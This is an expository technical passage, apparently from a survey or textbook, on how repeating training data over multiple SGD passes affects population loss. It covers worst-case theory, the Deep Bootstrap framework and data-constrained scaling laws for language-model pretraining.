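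The construction for the second pass shows how repeated passes can raise the population loss. Each training example is a random subset of a collection of directions, with each direction included with probability ½. The loss on an example is high when the weights point in one of its directions. The collection contains more than 2ⁿ directions, so with probability at least ½, some direction appears in none of the n training examples. Moving the weights in that direction keeps this part of the training loss at its minimum but raises the population loss, because half of all fresh examples contain the direction.

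SGD cannot find the missing direction during the first pass because it has not yet used all the examples. A second term in the loss, with kinks at the starting point, lets the weights record which examples SGD has used. From the second pass on, the gradients depend on this record and move the weights in the missing direction. If SGD draws examples at random instead of cycling through them, the same thing happens after about n ln n steps, when it has probably drawn all n examples. For 50,000 examples, this is about 11 epochs.

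The theorem shows how the excess loss changes with n but gives little idea of its size. For runs of at least 34 passes, the proof guarantees an excess of only about min{η√T, 1}/24,000. The construction also needs about 512 parameters per training example, although many neural networks have that many.

Smaller steps avoid the damage but take a long time. For two passes over 50,000 examples, the best step size is of order T^{−3/4}, and the excess is then about 0.11, ignoring constants, compared with 0.0045 for a single pass. SGD can bring the excess back to order 1/√n by taking n² steps of size n^{−3/2}, which for 50,000 examples means 50,000 passes with a step size of about 10⁻⁷.

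It is still an open question how quickly repeated passes can harm the population loss when the loss is smooth. For linear regression, which has a smooth and convex loss, repeating the data can help a lot. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) considers n examples with d features and label noise of variance s². For large n, the excess population loss after one pass is at least of order κs²d/n, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature. With many passes and a suitable schedule, it falls to about s²d/(2n), whatever κ is. A single pass can therefore be worse by a factor of order 1,000 if the curvature in one direction is 1,000 times that in another. Steps small enough to average out the noise in the steep direction make too little progress in the shallow one during a single pass, and further passes allow more steps.

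## What changes when the model sees each example only once?

When SGD uses each training example only once, every gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the population loss. The run then minimises the population loss directly, and nobody needs to bound the generalisation gap. This works because the weights w_t depend only on the examples from earlier steps, so the next example z_t is still a fresh draw:

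E[∇f(w_t; z_t) | w_t] = ∇F(w_t).

In a second pass, w_t depends on z_t, so the equation fails. Suppose the loss is (w − z)²/2, so the population loss is lowest at the mean of the distribution. One pass with step sizes 1/t makes w the average of the n training examples. The gradients on those examples, w − z_i, then add up to zero. The population gradient is the difference between this average and the distribution's mean, which is typically s/√n in size if the examples have standard deviation s. Further passes over the same examples cannot reduce this difference.

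The argument also fails if SGD draws examples at random with replacement. With 50,000 examples, the first repeat typically comes after about 280 steps. One-pass theorems therefore assume that SGD goes through the dataset in order, without repeats.

### Steps and data become one budget

With unbiased gradients, the convergence theorem of Ghadimi and Lan applies to a smooth population loss just as it did to the training loss, with Δ as the initial gap in the population loss and σ² as the variance over fresh examples. After one pass of single-example steps, the average squared gradient of the population loss is at most

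√(8Δβσ²/n).

The length of the gradient falls as n^{−1/4}. Each step uses a new example, so when all constants equal 1, the 80,000 steps that guarantee ε = 0.1 require 80,000 examples. The stability-based bound on the population gradient gives about 23 billion.

When the model sees each example only once, batches above the critical size waste data as well as computation. Variance reduction lowers the number of examples needed. STORM, a variance-reduction method, uses each example at only one step, so under mean-squared smoothness the norm of the population gradient falls as n^{−1/3}, where n is the number of examples.

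As with the training loss, a small gradient does not bound the population loss without an extra assumption such as the PL condition.

For convex losses, we can bound the population loss itself after one pass. The classical argument for the training loss still applies, so with a step size of D/(G√n) the averaged iterate exceeds the lowest population loss by at most DG/√n, as Hardt and colleagues recall. The proof does not require smoothness, and no algorithm can achieve a better rate than 1/√n in general.

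This argument applies only to the first pass, and the lower bound of Vansover-Hager and colleagues on the harm from repeating examples applies only from the end of the second pass. How quickly the population loss worsens during the second pass is an open question.

### A fixed training set and an endless stream

Image classifiers trained for many passes over the same data often behave almost as if every example were new. *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi, 2020) compares networks trained on a fixed set with identical networks trained on a stream of fresh examples. It expresses the fixed-set network's test error as the stream network's test error after the same number of steps, plus a difference called the bootstrap error.

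CIFAR-10 is too small to supply such a stream, so they generated 6 million similar images with a diffusion model and labelled them with a classifier that is 98.5 per cent accurate. One copy of each network trained on 50,000 of these images for 100 passes, and the other trained on 5 million images for one pass. Both copies used the same architecture, step sizes, data augmentation and batch size of 128, and a full run took each about 39,000 steps. They stopped both copies once the one trained on 50,000 images reached 1 per cent training error, because after that it hardly changes while the other keeps improving.

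The two copies ended with similar soft errors on test images, although one had seen 100 times as many different images. Soft error is one minus the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The result held for networks ranging from fully connected to convolutional, and for initial step sizes of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. For 500 randomly chosen convolutional networks with 70,000 to 5.5 million parameters, the difference was often within 3 per cent. A further test on real photographs of dogs and birds used a fixed set of 10,000 images. Its stream was only approximate, because it repeated 155,000 images up to eight times with random cropping and flipping.

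These networks could have a large generalisation gap but a small bootstrap error. For example, a convolutional network with 6.6 million parameters and a fully connected one with 1.17 billion both fitted 50,000 images almost perfectly. The fully connected network can represent every function that the convolutional one can, but it did much worse on test images. It also learned much more slowly from the stream than the convolutional network did, and its test performance was nearly the same whether it trained on the stream or the fixed set.

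The size of the training set mainly determined how long a network could match the test error of one that saw each example only once. When Nakkiran and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on sets of different sizes, its test error followed roughly the same curve each time. With more images, the network took longer to fit its training set, so its test error followed the curve further down.

### Does training faster mean generalising better after all?

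Hardt and colleagues recommended the models that reach a low training error fastest. The experiment supports a modified version of this advice, in which the best models are those whose test error falls fastest as they train on fresh data.

Comparing networks by how fast they learn from a stream of new examples can give a different result from comparing them by how fast they fit a fixed training set. Random cropping and flipping hardly changed how fast the ResNet-18 learned from the stream, but made it take longer to fit the fixed set, which gave it more time to improve. Anyone who picked the network that fitted its training set fastest would have picked the one without augmentation. This may help explain why Jiang and colleagues found that networks that fitted CIFAR-10 faster tended to have larger generalisation gaps.

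The stream comparison also works for random labels, which rule out an explanation based on uniform stability. A network trained on random labels does no better than guessing on test images, whether it reuses a fixed set of examples or sees fresh ones.

However, Nakkiran and colleagues found larger bootstrap errors with small training sets and without augmentation. The error can also grow during epoch-wise double descent. Even in linear regression, with 1,000 features and only 20 examples, training on the stream did far better than training on the fixed set.

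The comparison also depends on the measure used. The test losses of the two ResNet-18s diverged sharply while their soft errors stayed close. A network that keeps training on data it has already fitted grows more confident, so its mistakes add more to the test loss. Two networks can also have the same soft error but different accuracy. Suppose there are two classes and each label is wrong with probability 0.1. A network trained on the stream learns to give the likelier class a probability of 0.9, and if it always chooses that class, it is wrong on 10 per cent of fresh labels. A network that has memorised noisy labels may reproduce the noise on new images, which makes it wrong on 18 per cent. Both have a soft error of 18 per cent.

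The framework also does not explain why some networks learn quickly from fresh data. Convergence theory guarantees only that the population gradient becomes small, and measuring the loss curve on a stream of fresh examples takes far more data than the fixed training set contains.

### Repeating text in language-model pretraining

Language-model pretraining comes closest to training on a stream of fresh examples, because most large models have trained on their text only once. The loss on each new batch, measured before the step, is an unbiased estimate of the population loss, so the training curve also tracks test loss. But high-quality text is running short, and developers increasingly repeat it.

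Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters. Four passes were almost as good as fresh text. The largest model ended with only 0.5 per cent higher validation loss after four passes over 44 billion tokens than after one pass over 178 billion. They fitted the worth of K passes over U tokens as

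U · (1 + R*(1 − e^{−(K−1)/R*})) fresh tokens, with R* ≈ 15.

By this formula, 4 passes over the same text are worth about 3.7 passes of fresh text, 16 passes are worth about 10.5, and no number of passes is worth more than about 16. The paper that gives the formula notes that the value of the first few repeats agrees with the Deep Bootstrap.

The formula cannot describe overfitting, because its predicted loss never rises with more passes. In the paper that introduced it, the loss of models trained for 44 passes increased partway through training. Chai and Xiong found that about a quarter of their runs with repeated data ended with a higher loss than a run that made a single pass over the same text.

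Newer formulas add a penalty for repetition. In their tests on models with 23 to 361 million parameters, Chai and Xiong compared repeated text with the same amount of fresh text. The excess loss, in bits per byte of text, was about

0.0203 · z^{1.07},

where z is the number of extra passes divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. Suppose a model trains on 20 tokens per parameter in total. With four passes over 5 unique tokens per parameter, z is 0.6 and the penalty is about 0.012. With 16 passes over 1.25, z is 12 and the penalty is about 0.29, or 25 times as large.

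Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, fitted a similar penalty and used it to choose model sizes. For 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of computation, their formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, while that of Muennighoff and colleagues gave 950 million parameters and seven passes. When Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, the larger one had the lower perplexity (the exponential of the loss), 17.73 against 19.34. They attribute the disagreement to the single-pass curve that Muennighoff and colleagues took from another study, which fitted their own single-pass runs poorly.

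The best number of passes depends on the model size, the amount of text and the weight decay, as the table shows.

| Unique tokens | Parameters | Weight decay | Passes with the lowest loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 150 million | 0.8 | 16 | Kim and colleagues |
| 200 million | 300 million | 1.6 | 16 | Kim and colleagues |
| 200 million | 600 million | 3.2 | 8 | Kim and colleagues |
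| 200 million | 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 | Kim and colleagues |
| 1 billion | 59 million | None | Still no clear rise after 64 | Chai and Xiong |
| 1 billion | 127 million | None | About 15 | Chai and Xiong |
| 1 billion | 2 billion | None | About 4 | Chai and Xiong |
| 2.5 per parameter | 23 million to 1.2 billion | None | About 4 | Chai and Xiong |

The best number of passes over the same text is lower for larger models, but it hardly changes if the text grows with the model. The 1.4-billion-parameter model had far less text per parameter than the 2-billion-parameter one, but its best number of passes was twice as high. Strong weight decay is a likely reason, although the optimisers and datasets also differed.

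Other experiments isolate the effect of weight decay. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model with 257 million parameters on 100 million tokens for many passes. Its validation loss was 3.88 with the usual weight decay of 0.1 and 3.42 with a much stronger one. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1 cut the repetition penalty by about 70 per cent, but raised the loss of single-pass runs at every compute budget. This fits the theory, since protection against memorising examples doesn't help a model that sees each one only once.

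Randomly splitting words into different tokens on each pass has a similar effect. In Chai and Xiong's tests, this raised the loss after 1 or 4 passes but lowered it after 8 or 16.

The kind of text also matters. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that repeated mathematical text could largely replace new mathematical text, but heavily repeated Wikipedia text could not. It concludes that no single threshold holds for every domain.

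Researchers also disagree about whether a repeated token becomes more or less valuable as the number of tokens per parameter grows. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) infers from a fitted formula that its value falls, whereas Chai and Xiong found that it rises. Chai and Xiong read the value directly from measured single-pass loss curves. This is more reliable where the curves are flat, because a small error in a fitted loss then produces a large error in the estimated amount of data.

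### Which parts of the theory apply to repeated text?

Linear regression shows why the first repeats help so much. In the earlier model with power-law curvatures j^{−a}, SGD learns about k = T^{1/a} directions in T steps. If direction j contributes j^{−b} to the initial loss, with a ≥ b > 1, the unlearned directions leave a loss of about k^{1−b}. Learning k directions from n noisy examples also adds an error of about k/n. More steps help until these two errors are equal, at k = n^{1/b}, which takes n^{a/b} steps, or n^{a/b−1} passes over the data.

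Ignoring constants, for a = 2, b = 1.5 and a million examples, one pass learns about 1,000 directions and leaves an excess loss of about 0.03. The best run makes 100 passes, learns 10,000 directions and leaves an excess loss of about 0.01. *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (2025) proves these rates. For up to n^{a/b} steps, k passes over n examples match one pass over kn fresh examples, to within a constant factor.

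The limit rises with the dataset size n, so larger datasets can be repeated more often. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* proves a similar result for SGD with a constant step size on strongly convex regression problems, where the useful number of passes grows as log n. In its language-model experiments, with up to 200 billion repeated tokens, the number of passes at which the benefit levelled off also grew in proportion to log n.

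Worst-case theory is a poorer guide to the effect of repeating data. The collapse that Vansover-Hager and colleagues constructed for the second pass does not appear in language models, where Chai and Xiong found that a token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The convex stability bound of Hardt and colleagues grows with the number of passes, but it does not depend on the number of parameters or the amount of text. The measured penalty depends on the ratio of the two, as the k/n error in linear regression does.

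A model with a smaller generalisation gap can also have a higher loss on new text. Chai and Xiong trained models on the same billion tokens, repeating each portion of the text several times in a row instead of going through all the text once per pass. This almost closed the gap between the loss on text the models had seen and the loss on new text, but it raised the loss on new text by up to 0.46 bits per byte.
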